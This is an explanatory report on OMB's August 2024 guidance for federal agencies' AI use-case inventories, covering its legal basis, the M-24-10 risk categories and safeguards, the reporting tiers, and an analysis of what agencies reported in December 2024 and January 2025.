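# OMB's August 2024 guidance on federal AI use-case inventories

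## Federal AI inventories before August 2024

On August 14, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, issued its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*. The guidance required most agencies to list and publish their AI use cases, meaning specific scenarios in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. For the first time, agencies also had to label the uses that could affect people's rights or safety and report whether the required safeguards were in place.

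A December 2020 executive order first required federal agencies to inventory their AI use cases, and Congress put the requirement into statute two years later. OMB set safeguards for federal AI use in March 2024, in memorandum M-24-10.

### Two executive orders and a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, on December 3, 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) gave the Chief Information Officers Council, an interagency body, 60 days to set a format for the inventories. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, and had to do so again every year. After completing its inventory, an agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it, to the extent practicable. Agencies also had to check the AI they were already using against the order's principles and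 plan to fix or retire whatever fell short.

The order did not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or the independent regulatory agencies. It also excluded national security systems, research and development, and AI inside "common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems".

Congress also required inventories in the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on December 23, 2022. Section 7225, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, directs OMB's director to require every agency head to prepare an inventory of AI use cases, share it with other agencies and publish it. The Department of Defense is exempt. The Act encourages but does not require OMB to set up a central public directory. The inventory requirement runs for five years from early 2023, so it lapses around February 2028 unless Congress renews it.

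President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and instructions for tracking and reporting use cases, and it required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, rated the reporting instructions as fully implemented as of June 2024, when they were still in draft. OMB issued the final version in August, replacing the inventory guidance issued under the 2020 order.

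Of these three instruments, only the Act is a statute, which binds later presidents until Congress changes it. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Executive Order 13960 has survived two changes of administration, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites it, along with the Act, as a basis for the inventories.

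However, section 7225 of the Act only requires agencies to prepare and publish a list. It does not require them to flag risky uses or describe safeguards. Another statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to issue and keep updating a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, which must identify best practices against discriminatory impact. But it lets OMB choose which practices are mandatory. A new administration therefore inherited a legal duty to continue the inventories, but had fairly wide discretion over the parts that were new in 2024.

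### What GAO found in the early inventories

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, leaving out Defense, on which GAO had recently reported. It compared the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022 with the Chief Information Officers Council's instructions. The council issued those instructions in October 2021, ten months after an order that had allowed 60 days for them.

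Twenty of the 23 agencies had an inventory. Of the other three, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration reported no AI uses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt as an independent regulator. The 20 inventories listed 1,241 use cases, and agencies made 888 of them public. NASA (390) and the Department of Commerce (285) accounted for more than half of the total. Almost half of the use cases were planned, and only about 200 were in current use.

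Five agencies gave complete information for every use they listed: the Office of Personnel Management, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation, and the Departments of Justice and Education. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data:

- Thirteen agencies left out required fields, such as the stage of development or whether the public could see the entry.
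- Nine agencies invented their own answers for the stage of development, in 151 entries. Veterans Affairs wrote "FDA approved".
- Nine agencies listed research and development projects, which the instructions excluded. These made up 277 entries, more than a fifth of the total.
- Four agencies listed some uses twice.
- The Departments of Homeland Security and State listed uses that they later decided were not AI at all. State removed 15 of them.

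Agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions. The form was also partly at fault. Veterans Affairs officials told the auditors that none of the permitted stages fitted their systems and that the form had no "other" option.

In this audit, GAO checked whether each listed use had its required details but did not search agencies for unlisted uses, so an agency could have complete entries and still have left uses out. The Department of Justice was among the five agencies with complete entries, and GAO counted four entries in its inventory. The audit is good evidence that the lists were unreliable as data, but GAO did not estimate how much AI was missing from them.

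GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but the corrections came slowly. In March 2024, Homeland Security cited its 2023 inventory as proof that it had corrected the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained. Agriculture, Energy and Interior promised to correct their inventories by December 2024.

### The 2023 list and its critics

In 2023 the White House combined the agencies' public postings into one database on AI.gov, according to *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases* by FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology. FedScoop later put the exact number of use cases at 710, fewer than the 888 public entries GAO had counted for fiscal 2022. Some of the drop may come from agencies deleting research projects that never belonged in the inventories, but it could equally reflect worse reporting.

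Experts and researchers interviewed for FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures* called the release a step in the right direction and asked for better formatting, more transparency and more information in each entry. Lynne Parker, a former White House official who had worked on Executive Order 13960, wanted OMB to start from the inventories' purposes, which she told FedScoop were to inform the public, let agencies see what others in government were using, and feed into policy on responsible use. A list of names and short summaries serves the second purpose fairly well but does little for the third, because readers can't tell a spam filter from a system that helps decide who gets benefits.

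After reports of uneven compliance, an OMB spokesperson acknowledged problems with the inventory process to FedScoop and clarified that an agency not using AI must post a statement saying so. Without that statement, a missing inventory could mean either that the agency had no AI or that it had ignored the order.

### M-24-10: which uses count as risky

OMB itself missed the September 2021 deadline that the AI in Government Act set for its memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and by November 2023 GAO had found only a draft. OMB issued the final memorandum, signed by its director, Shalanda Young, on March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) directed agencies to identify their risky uses, starting with the 2024 inventory, and to report how they were managing the risks. The rules now also covered independent regulatory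 agencies, which both executive orders had left out, because the underlying statutes define "agency" more broadly.

M-24-10 defines two categories of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and a use can fall into both. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output directly sets off an action or is a principal basis for a decision, and that action or decision could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets, even if no harm occurs.

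Both definitions depend on the phrase "principal basis". Young instructed agencies to look at whether the particular output serves as one, but the memorandum never defines the phrase. "A" principal basis suggests that there can be several, so a human signature on the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the category. The memorandum also leaves to judgment how much weight an official must give a score before it becomes a principal basis.

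To limit that discretion, Young attached two non-exhaustive lists, each with 14 categories of purposes that agencies must presume to be risky. The safety list includes controlling dams, power grids and nuclear reactors, moving vehicles autonomously, and detecting weapons. The rights list includes facial recognition and crime forecasting in law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration cases, screening of job applicants and tenants, and decisions on eligibility for benefits. Both lists include medical diagnosis and treatment.

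The lists use a looser test than the definitions, covering any use that serves to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Suppose a model flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and an investigator weighs the flag against a lot of other evidence. The flag may well influence the outcome significantly, which puts the model on the rights list, without being a principal basis for the decision. In such cases, an agency has room to argue against the presumption.

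### The minimum practices

Uses in either category must meet a set of safeguards that OMB calls minimum practices. Nine apply to both categories. The agency must:

- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data;
- test the AI's performance in a real-world context;
- obtain an independent evaluation from a reviewer with no direct part in developing the system;
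- monitor the AI continuously for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety;
- have people review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification;
- reduce new risks as they emerge, and stop using the AI if they stay unacceptable;
- train the AI's operators and assess them;
- add human oversight to decisions that could significantly affect rights or safety, or a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough;
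- give public notice and plain-language documentation, including through the inventory entry.

Six more apply only to rights-impacting AI. The agency must:

- look for disparities between demographic groups and for data that stands in for a protected trait such as race, and correct harmful bias;
- consult affected communities and take their feedback into account;
- keep monitoring for discrimination after deployment;
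- notify people when the AI contributes to an adverse decision about them;
- offer human review and a possible remedy to people who contest the result;
- let people opt out in favor of a human alternative, where practicable.

The independent reviewer can be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, an agency oversight board or another office in the same agency. Several of the practices on the second list do not apply where they conflict with other law or are impractical. The opt-out does not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crime.

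An agency that had not implemented the practices for a given use by December 1, 2024 had to stop using that AI until it complied. The intelligence agencies were exempt, and so was AI that an agency was testing solely to decide whether to buy it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement was left to OMB and the agencies' own officials.

### Determinations, extensions and waivers

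An agency had three lawful ways to keep a risky-looking system running without all the safeguards, and they are easy to confuse. The memorandum's appendix adds to the confusion by saying a Chief AI Officer can have "waived" the presumption, while the main text calls that step a determination.

| | Who grants it | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | The agency's Chief AI Officer | A use on the presumed lists does not in fact meet either definition | The minimum practices do not apply |
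| Extension | OMB, at the agency's request | The use cannot feasibly meet the practices by the deadline | Up to one more year to comply, with no renewal |
| Waiver | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Compliance would increase overall risk to rights or safety, or unacceptably impede critical operations | One or more practices do not apply to that use |

A determination is an agency's claim about what the system does. An agency seeking a waiver accepts that the system is risky but argues that a particular safeguard would do more harm than good. An agency seeking an extension accepts all the requirements but asks for more time, so it must explain how it will limit the risks in the meantime and how it will eventually comply.

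Under M-24-10, OMB decides whether to grant extensions, but an agency's Chief AI Officer makes determinations and grants waivers without needing OMB's approval. That officer is responsible for both promoting AI in the agency and managing its risks. They cannot delegate either decision, must base it on a written risk assessment of the specific system, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Each year the agency must certify that its determinations and waivers are still valid and publish a summary with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

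### Common commercial products

Executive Order 13960 exempted AI embedded in common commercial products. The Advancing American AI Act has similar wording, but only in its definition of an "artificial intelligence system", a term its inventory section does not use. M-24-10 contains no such exemption. It covers AI that agencies develop, use or procure, with exceptions for matters such as basic research, regulatory work and national security systems. Under the memo, no system is too simple to count as AI.

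An AI feature in an office program therefore falls within the memorandum's scope, but the minimum practices would apply only if an agency used the feature's output for something that affects rights or safety. OMB's detailed instructions, rather than M-24-10 itself, were to determine whether agencies had to list such features in their inventories.

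## What the August 2024 guidance required

OMB's seven-page reporting guidance of August 14, 2024, required agencies to inventory their AI use cases individually, report totals for certain uses they did not list individually, and report their determinations, extensions and waivers under M-24-10. Agencies also had to list AI features in commercial products, such as office software.

### What counted as a use of AI

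For its definition of AI, OMB quoted the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which has five overlapping parts. AI includes systems and techniques that:

- perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learn from experience and improve when given data;
- solve tasks that require human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
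- aim to think or act like a human, a group in which the statute includes neural networks;
- approximate a cognitive task, as machine learning does;
- aim to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that plans and makes decisions to reach a goal.

The second part alone could cover much ordinary software. But OMB also repeated the technical notes from M-24-10, which exclude robotic process automation (software that repeats clerical steps), any other system that follows only human-written rules, and systems that learn solely by copying an observed practice exactly.

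Whether a system counts as AI under this definition therefore depends on how it works, regardless of the harm it could cause. A script that rejects every applicant above an income limit doesn't count, even if it turns away thousands of people. But an agency had to list even a small statistical model that learned from past examples how to sort incoming mail.

The inventories count scenarios rather than products. An agency that uses one chatbot for two jobs could reasonably report one use case or two. The Department of Health and Human Services cautioned readers of its 2024 inventory that use cases "come in various sizes", so a longer inventory doesn't necessarily mean more AI.

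Agencies had to list planned, new and existing uses. A use counted as planned once the agency had put money or other resources into it, or had formally approved a plan to develop or buy it. An idea in a strategy paper did not qualify. Agencies also had to keep retired uses from earlier inventories on the list and mark them as no longer in use. The requirements covered both standalone AI and AI inside other systems, whether built by agency staff or a contractor. Agencies that were unsure about a use were to "err on the side of inclusion", unless one of the exclusions applied.

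### Exclusions, totals and withheld details

OMB excluded AI used as a component of a national security system, AI used within the intelligence community, and most research and development. Agencies did not have to list these uses or include them in any total.

The research exclusion had two exceptions. Agencies had to list a research project if they were already using it to control or significantly influence decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement to move it into operations. For example, a diagnostic model still under study at a veterans' hospital would belong in the inventory if doctors were already relying on it to choose patients' treatment. This test is more workable than the earlier blanket exclusion, which several agencies had misapplied.

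The Department of Defense did not have to list its uses individually, but it had to report aggregate metrics, or totals, for them to OMB and the public. Other agencies had to report the same totals for any uses whose release would conflict with law or governmentwide policy, for example because a Freedom of Information Act exemption applied. M-24-10 had specified that the totals must cover how many of the unlisted uses affect rights or safety, and whether those uses comply with the minimum practices.

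If only some details of a use were sensitive, the agency had to list the use and omit only those details. For example, an agency that uses a model to detect fraudulent claims might have a legal basis for withholding the warning signs the model looks for, since fraudsters could use them, but that would not justify leaving the model out of the inventory.

Under OMB's guidance, an agency could not withhold an AI use merely because the public never interacts with it. It also could not withhold one to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error, or to spare an organization embarrassment. The agency had to justify each use it withheld and describe it to OMB if it could lawfully do so. But the guidance did not require the agency to publish its justifications. Outsiders would see at most the total number of withheld uses, and would have to rely on OMB to identify inadequate justifications.

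These categories are easy to confuse, and OMB's own documents added to the confusion. The guidance refers readers to Section III for the rules on aggregate metrics, but those rules are in Section II. In December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the web page for its government-wide file, listed Defense Department uses and legally protected uses together with research and national security systems as "excluded categories". A reader of that page could easily conclude that Defense did not have to report anything publicly.

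### The three tiers of Appendix A

Agencies filled in an online form for each use case. Appendix A divided the form's 47 fields into three tiers, and an agency's answers to the first tier determined how much more it had to report.

The first tier had 12 fields, which agencies had to complete for every use they listed individually. Agencies had to give the use's name, the agency and bureau, a contact address, the topic area, the purpose and expected benefits, and the system's outputs. They also had to state the stage of development, whether the use relied solely on commercial or freely available products, and whether to withhold the entry from the public. In the last field, they had to classify the use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither.

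The second tier has 22 fields and applies to "a subset" of uses, depending on their stage of development. Agencies had to choose from fixed stages and could no longer make up their own, but Appendix A does not list the permitted stages or specify which questions start at which stage. HHS sorted its 2024 entries into five stages: initiated, acquisition or development, implementation and assessment, operation and maintenance, and retired.

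Many second-tier questions concern dates, contracts, personal data and code. Several others would mainly interest managers, such as how long the team waited for developer tools and whether it received timely answers to its requests for computing resources.

The third tier has 13 fields and applies only to rights- or safety-impacting uses. Agencies had to report whether they had requested an extension and how far they had implemented the minimum practices.

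A hypothetical federal agency that pays a cash benefit can illustrate what the public would learn. For a year, the agency has used a contractor-built model, trained on past decisions, to score how likely each new applicant is to qualify. Caseworkers see the score and usually deny the lowest-scoring applications. M-24-10 lists eligibility decisions among the purposes presumed to be rights-impacting, and the agency accepts that label for the tool.

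A reader would learn from the first tier which bureau runs the tool, what it is for and that it produces an eligibility score, as well as that it is in operation and that the agency considers it rights-impacting. In the public version, the agency could replace the staff contact with a general address and delete the entry's ID number. Without the number, the tool is harder to follow from one year's inventory to the next, particularly if the agency renames it.

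The second tier would add the date the tool went into use and the contract number, which might help a reader trace the vendor. The agency would also report that the tool handles personal information, whether its senior privacy official had assessed the risks, and that it had trained the tool on its own past decisions. It would have to disclose any use of age or sex as an input and state whether it had access to the code. An agency that cannot inspect a contractor's model has fewer ways to test it.

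In the third tier, the agency would report whether it had completed an impact assessment, tested the tool in real conditions, obtained an independent evaluation and set up monitoring. It would have to describe the main risks and what it had done about unequal performance across demographic groups. It would also report how it tells people about the AI, how it consulted affected groups, and whether applicants can appeal or opt out.

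The entry would contain far more than the names and short summaries in the 2023 list, but little that would help an applicant who had lost the benefit challenge the score. Only two of the 13 third-tier fields take free text, and the rest are multiple choice. The agency would report that it had tested the tool and completed an impact assessment, but it would not have to give the error rate or publish the assessment. No field records how many people the tool has scored. Two of the minimum practices have no field of their own: training the staff who operate the AI, and telling people when it contributed to a decision against them.

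The agency could also have kept the tool out of the third tier if its Chief AI Officer had determined that the score was not a principal basis for the decision, because caseworkers also read the file. The agency would then have answered "neither" to the last first-tier question and would not have had to answer the other 13 questions. The tool would still have appeared in the inventory and on a separate public list of determinations, but with no information about testing, bias or appeals.

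### Deadlines and what agencies had to publish

OMB spread the reporting over two months at the end of 2024:

| Deadline | What was due | What agencies had to send OMB | What they had to make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15 | Extension requests | A justification, the safeguards in place meanwhile, and a plan to comply | No separate publication |
| December 1 | Determinations | A recertified list, with a form for each | The list |
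| December 1 | Waivers | A recertified list, with a form for each | A summary of each waiver and its justification |
| December 16 | Inventories | A form for each use case | A spreadsheet file of all releasable uses |
| Annually, no date given | Aggregate metrics | A form | The totals |

OMB mentioned only a public list of determinations in the August guidance, but M-24-10 still required agencies to publish the reasons for them. An agency that used no AI had to tell OMB and post a notice on its website.

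Neither document required agencies to publish their reasons for seeking an extension. The third tier of Appendix A includes a yes-or-no question on whether the agency had requested one, so the inventory would show which tools were behind on compliance. According to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a page from the federal Chief Information Officers Council, OMB decided these requests by weighing the agency's reasons for missing the deadline, its steps to comply and limit risk in the meantime, and the disruption to critical services if the AI had to go offline. The public had no right to see any of that for a particular tool, which is strange because agencies had to explain their waivers publicly.

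The order of the deadlines also created a practical problem. To request an extension by October 15, an agency had to know which of its uses were rights- or safety-impacting and which minimum practices it would miss, but the full inventory was not due until two months later. An agency that found a risky tool in November while compiling its inventory could no longer request an extension. It would have to meet the minimum practices within weeks, find grounds for a waiver, or stop using the tool.

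### Changes from the March draft

OMB had released a draft of the guidance on March 28, 2024, the same day as M-24-10. FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* (2024) reported that OMB invited comments without setting a clear deadline. The draft already included the online form and the spreadsheet file. Drew Myklegard, the deputy federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that OMB expected to revise its policy as it went: "We’re not going to get it right the first time."

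The draft of M-24-10 had already drawn roughly 196 public comments, which Myklegard said was more than any earlier OMB memorandum had received. In response, OMB added to the final memorandum a duty to report aggregate metrics and rules for reporting determinations and waivers.

MeriTalk (2024), a trade publication on government technology, reported that OMB sent the final guidance to agencies on August 14 and made it public on a later Friday. FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024) compared the final guidance with the draft. The biggest change was that OMB dropped two exclusions, one for AI that performs a standalone task a single time and one for unmodified commercial or free products used for routine productivity tasks. The second exclusion was much like the exemption in Executive Order 13960.

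Dropping the commercial exclusion closed a loophole. A general-purpose chatbot is an unmodified commercial product, and staff can use it to tidy up an email or to summarize an applicant's file before deciding on a claim. Under the draft, an agency might have called both uses routine. The change also made the inventory longer, with more trivial entries, although readers could filter some of them out using the new question about commercial products. A year later, OMB judged it "impracticable" to list every such use individually and let agencies report them in consolidated form.

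The final guidance also lets agencies remove entries that no longer meet the inclusion criteria, which FedScoop did not find in the draft. Agencies needed a way to remove the research projects and non-AI software that GAO had found in their early inventories, but OMB did not require them to explain removals. Someone comparing two years' inventories could see that an entry was gone, but not whether the agency had corrected a mistake or dropped something it should have kept.

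OMB added a section on extension requests and the footnote defining "planned" uses. It also cut the draft's specific instructions on what to include in the public disclosures about aggregate metrics and waivers. Agencies still had to publish both disclosures, but their contents were now governed only by the online forms and the broad requirements in M-24-10.

### How ready agencies were in the autumn of 2024

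M-24-10 gave each agency 180 days to publish either a plan for complying with it or a statement that the agency did not use AI and did not expect to. Only about half had done so by September 23, according to *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024). Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), eventually found plans from 31 of 50 agencies and reviewed them in November.

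The review's one positive finding was that many agencies had adopted the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, which gave them a common starting point. Otherwise, Tobin-Miyaji found the plans vague. The Securities and Exchange Commission had not yet begun to identify barriers to responsible AI use and planned to set up a working group to do so. Homeland Security's 13-page plan referred readers to four other documents totaling another 41 pages. The Department of Transportation's section on staffing covered hiring people to build AI but not people to evaluate it.

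One of EPIC's examples is an app, listed by Veterans Affairs, that monitors veterans' mental health by running in the background on their phones and tracking which apps they use. Another is Insight, a tool that Social Security Administration staff use to check disability decisions for possible errors. In an inspector general's survey, 20 percent of the users who responded reported problems with Insight's accuracy. Neither agency's plan mentioned its tool. Tobin-Miyaji concluded that the agencies had either failed to see that these uses were rights-impacting or were obscuring them.

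That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. M-24-10 did not require compliance plans to discuss individual tools, and both examples came from inventories that agencies compiled before they had to label rights-impacting uses. The plans were uninformative about these tools, so they can't show how an agency would classify a tool in December.

EPIC's complaint about the older inventory entries is stronger because anyone can check it against their text. The Treasury Department described one chatbot by naming its language model and software engine, without saying who was supposed to use it. OMB's August guidance encouraged plain language but did not require it, so agencies could keep writing entries like that. While M-24-10 was still in draft, EPIC had also asked OMB to make agencies disclose test results and completed incident reports, but Appendix A includes neither.

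The Department of Energy's plan is probably the most informative about readiness. The department wrote that it would review the uses it collected for the annual inventory, and any that staff reported during the year, to decide which affected rights or safety. Unless it finished that review well before the inventory was due, it would identify some of these uses only after the October 15 deadline for requesting extensions.

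## What agencies reported in December 2024 and January 2025

OMB published the 2024 consolidated inventory, its single government-wide file of the use cases that agencies had made public, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), the file came out on a Wednesday, two days after the December 16 deadline. Several agencies had not filed yet, and OMB added their inventories as they arrived. The summaries in its GitHub repository from December and January therefore give quite different totals:

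| | December 17, 2024 | January 23, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 37 | 41 | 4 |
| AI use cases | 1,757 | 2,133 | 376 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 227 | 351 | 124 |

The difference of 376 uses between OMB's December and January tables comes entirely from four late filers. The January table added the Department of Justice with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Justice had 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses and the other three had none, so the combined totals for the remaining 37 agencies did not change.

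Many published figures about the 2024 inventories come from the December file, which omits the Justice Department, including the FBI and the federal prisons. For example, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* that about 13 percent of the uses could affect rights or safety. Including the agencies that filed late raises the share to 16 percent.

The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page gives a total of 241 entries, one more than OMB's count, and describes this as a 1,507 percent increase from 2023, which implies 15 entries that year. Another department report gives the same percentage but 240 entries, although the percentage is correct only for 241.

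### Which agencies listed risky uses

Three departments listed most of the rights- or safety-impacting uses in OMB's January table:

| Agency | AI use cases | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| The other 37 agencies | 1,210 | 44 | 4% |

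The US Agency for International Development had 17 of the 44 in the last row, and the Social Security Administration had nine. Twenty-five of the 41 agencies listed none at all, including the Department of the Interior, which had 180 uses.

A Veterans Affairs spokesperson explained the department's high number in Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), saying that a large proportion of its AI uses are medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared after the same testing as devices in other hospitals. M-24-10 presumes that AI for medical diagnosis or treatment affects both rights and safety, so a scanner with an AI feature can easily fall into both categories. The department had also written an internal document that applied the definitions to typical uses and gave reasons for each classification.

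Health and Human Services reported more AI uses than any other agency but labeled only four as risky. Differences in the agencies' work may explain part of the gap with Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system. Health and Human Services does a lot of research and regulation, and pays for care that others provide.

Departments also count use cases differently, which affects the table. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared OMB's data files for 2023 to 2025 and found that Veterans Affairs had separate entries for two lines of ultrasound machine from the same manufacturer, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95. Justice combined some entries. It could list a commercial product once if several of its components used it for the same single purpose, and it also consolidated its "eLitigation"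 tools, which lawyers across the department use in different ways. Justice wrote that these tools operate in rights-impacting contexts but that particular uses might not qualify as rights-impacting, and it had started drafting a department-wide policy for them.

Justice counted at least one tool twice. PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners' risk of committing new crimes, has two entries in the 2024 file, both labeled rights-impacting. The 145 and the 124 are therefore counts of entries, and neither is a good measure of how many people the AI affects.

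### What the AI was for, and whether it was running

According to Martorana, about 46 percent of the uses in the December file were "mission-enabling", a category that covers internal work such as finance, personnel, procurement and cybersecurity. The Department of Labor, for instance, listed an assistant that answers staff questions about contracts. Another 13 percent were for health and medicine, and 9 percent were for government services, including benefits. Uses that affect the public more directly include a Veterans Affairs model that looks for fraudulent changes to the bank details on benefit payments, and Social Security tools that help the staff who decide disability claims.

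The inventory could include AI that an agency had only planned or was still testing. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) gives the definitions of the stages agencies could choose from. An "initiated" use needs only a documented purpose and high-level requirements. At the "implementation and assessment" stage, the agency is still testing the system's functions and security. Only "operation and maintenance" means the system has become part of the agency's work.

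At HHS, 104 of the 271 uses were in operation. Another 59 were at the initiation stage, 57 were in acquisition or development, 35 were in testing and 16 had been retired. Well over half of the uses in this inventory, the largest in the federal government, were therefore not in regular operation.

The government-wide pattern looks similar. Das and colleagues matched 1,332 of the 2024 entries to entries in the 2025 inventory. In 2024, agencies had reported 584 of these as in operation, 171 as in testing and 543 as not yet in testing. A year later, they had deployed 75 of those 543 and retired 128. The other 801 entries from 2024 had no match, so the proportions in the full inventory could differ somewhat, but many planned uses clearly never reached operation.

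### How much of the growth was new AI

The 2023 list had 710 uses, so the count had tripled by January 2025. Martorana, using the December total, wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use". The inventories can't support that claim, because they count the uses agencies listed, and both the rules and the agencies' methods had changed.

The Department of Justice is the clearest case of better reporting. All 42 of its components answered a department-wide request for information. In its plan for complying with M-24-10, the department also promised to check its procurement, privacy and IT records for AI uses. It surely adopted some new tools in 2024, but adoption alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold increase in reported uses in one year. Justice accounted for about 16 percent of the government-wide increase.

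OMB's decision to include routine commercial products increased the count. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell because of the clarified exclusion for research. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024, after reporting 390 for fiscal year 2022.

The evidence of real growth is better for generative AI. GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies and asked them to confirm which entries were generative, except at Veterans Affairs, where it relied on its own analysis. Total uses rose from 571 to 1,110, and generative uses rose from 32 to 282, accounting for 250 of the 539 additional uses. Public generative tools became widely available only in late 2022, so few of these entries are likely to be old systems that agencies had previously overlooked. However, 159 of the 282 were still in the initiation, acquisition or development stages, so the increase reflects agencies'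 plans at least as much as their use.

A Veterans Affairs official told Congress in January 2024 that the department had 40 AI uses in operation, and the inventory listed 130. Some of the increase must be new deployment, but if many of the entries are medical devices, some may have been in hospitals for years before anyone listed them as AI.

Comparing the 2023 and 2024 inventories entry by entry doesn't reliably show which AI uses were new. Das and colleagues could match only 254 uses between the two years, although OMB had told agencies to keep retired uses on the list. OMB's 2024 file had no ID numbers, and agencies often renamed, merged or split their entries. The 1,879 unmatched entries in the 2024 file are therefore a mixture of new AI, old AI that agencies listed for the first time, and old entries with new names. A more direct test would be to look for uses that began before the 2023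 inventory but were missing from it. The 2024 form asked for start dates, but the 2023 file had only ten fields, none of them for dates.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used the inventories along with federal jobs data and interviews with government technologists, and concluded that adoption had accelerated but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. That fits the evidence from generative AI. Federal AI use probably grew substantially in 2024, but the inventories can't be used to determine whether it doubled.

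### The 206 extensions

As of December 16, 2024, OMB had given agencies more time to meet the minimum practices for 206 rights- or safety-impacting uses, according to the CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). Agencies most often asked for extensions to obtain independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments.

The council's page doesn't state that the figure of 206 is out of the 227 risky uses agencies had identified, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Readers may still infer a share of 91 percent, because the page gives the 206 just after the 227.

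Homeland Security had 34 of the 227 uses but reportedly received five extensions. If that is right, at least 29 of the 227 uses had no extension, which leaves at most 198 that could have had one. At least eight of the 206 extensions must then have gone to uses outside the December list.

The Justice Department is the obvious candidate because it could have received extensions in time for the December count, even though its 124 risky uses were not yet public. Extension requests were due on October 15. Some extensions may also have gone to uses that agencies withheld from publication.

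Martorana's post also fits poorly with the 91 percent reading. Martorana wrote that OMB granted extensions "in select cases" and that agencies had completed independent evaluations for more than 70 percent of their risky uses. If the 70 percent refers to the 227 uses, at most 68 of them lacked an evaluation. If all 206 extensions also belonged to those 227 uses, at least 138 went to uses that already had an independent evaluation, one of the practices that agencies most often said they needed more time for. That is possible, since an agency might still have had other practices to finish, but it seems unlikely.

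The extension answers in the inventory can't resolve this, because they record requests rather than approvals and omit any use an agency withheld. The 206 extensions are best treated as a government-wide total, with the number of uses they were drawn from unknown. They would be 59 percent of the 351 risky uses public by late January, which is still a large share for an exception to a deadline.

### How many safeguards agencies had completed

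Martorana reported that by December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for people to contest the AI's result, opt out in favor of a human alternative, or both.

These rates probably describe only the 227 uses in the December file, which excluded Justice. At exactly 80 percent, about 182 of the 227 would have had an impact assessment. Adding Justice's 124 uses would lower the share to 52 percent if none of them had an assessment, or raise it to 87 percent if all of them did. For independent evaluations, starting from exactly 70 percent, the range is 45 to 81 percent. Justice said on its inventory page that information on risk mitigation would be "forthcoming", so readers in January had little basis for estimating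 where in either range the actual share fell.

Martorana also didn't specify which answers counted as complete. Both questions were multiple choice, so the rates depend on how OMB treated any answer between yes and no. They also depend on whether the denominator included AI that agencies were still building or buying, since an agency has less reason to have finished evaluating a system it hasn't yet received.

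The rates also don't measure how well agencies did the work. Martorana's numbers are evidence that agencies did much of the required paperwork before the deadline, but they don't show whether the systems performed well. Even so, this is more than the public knew about any earlier inventory.

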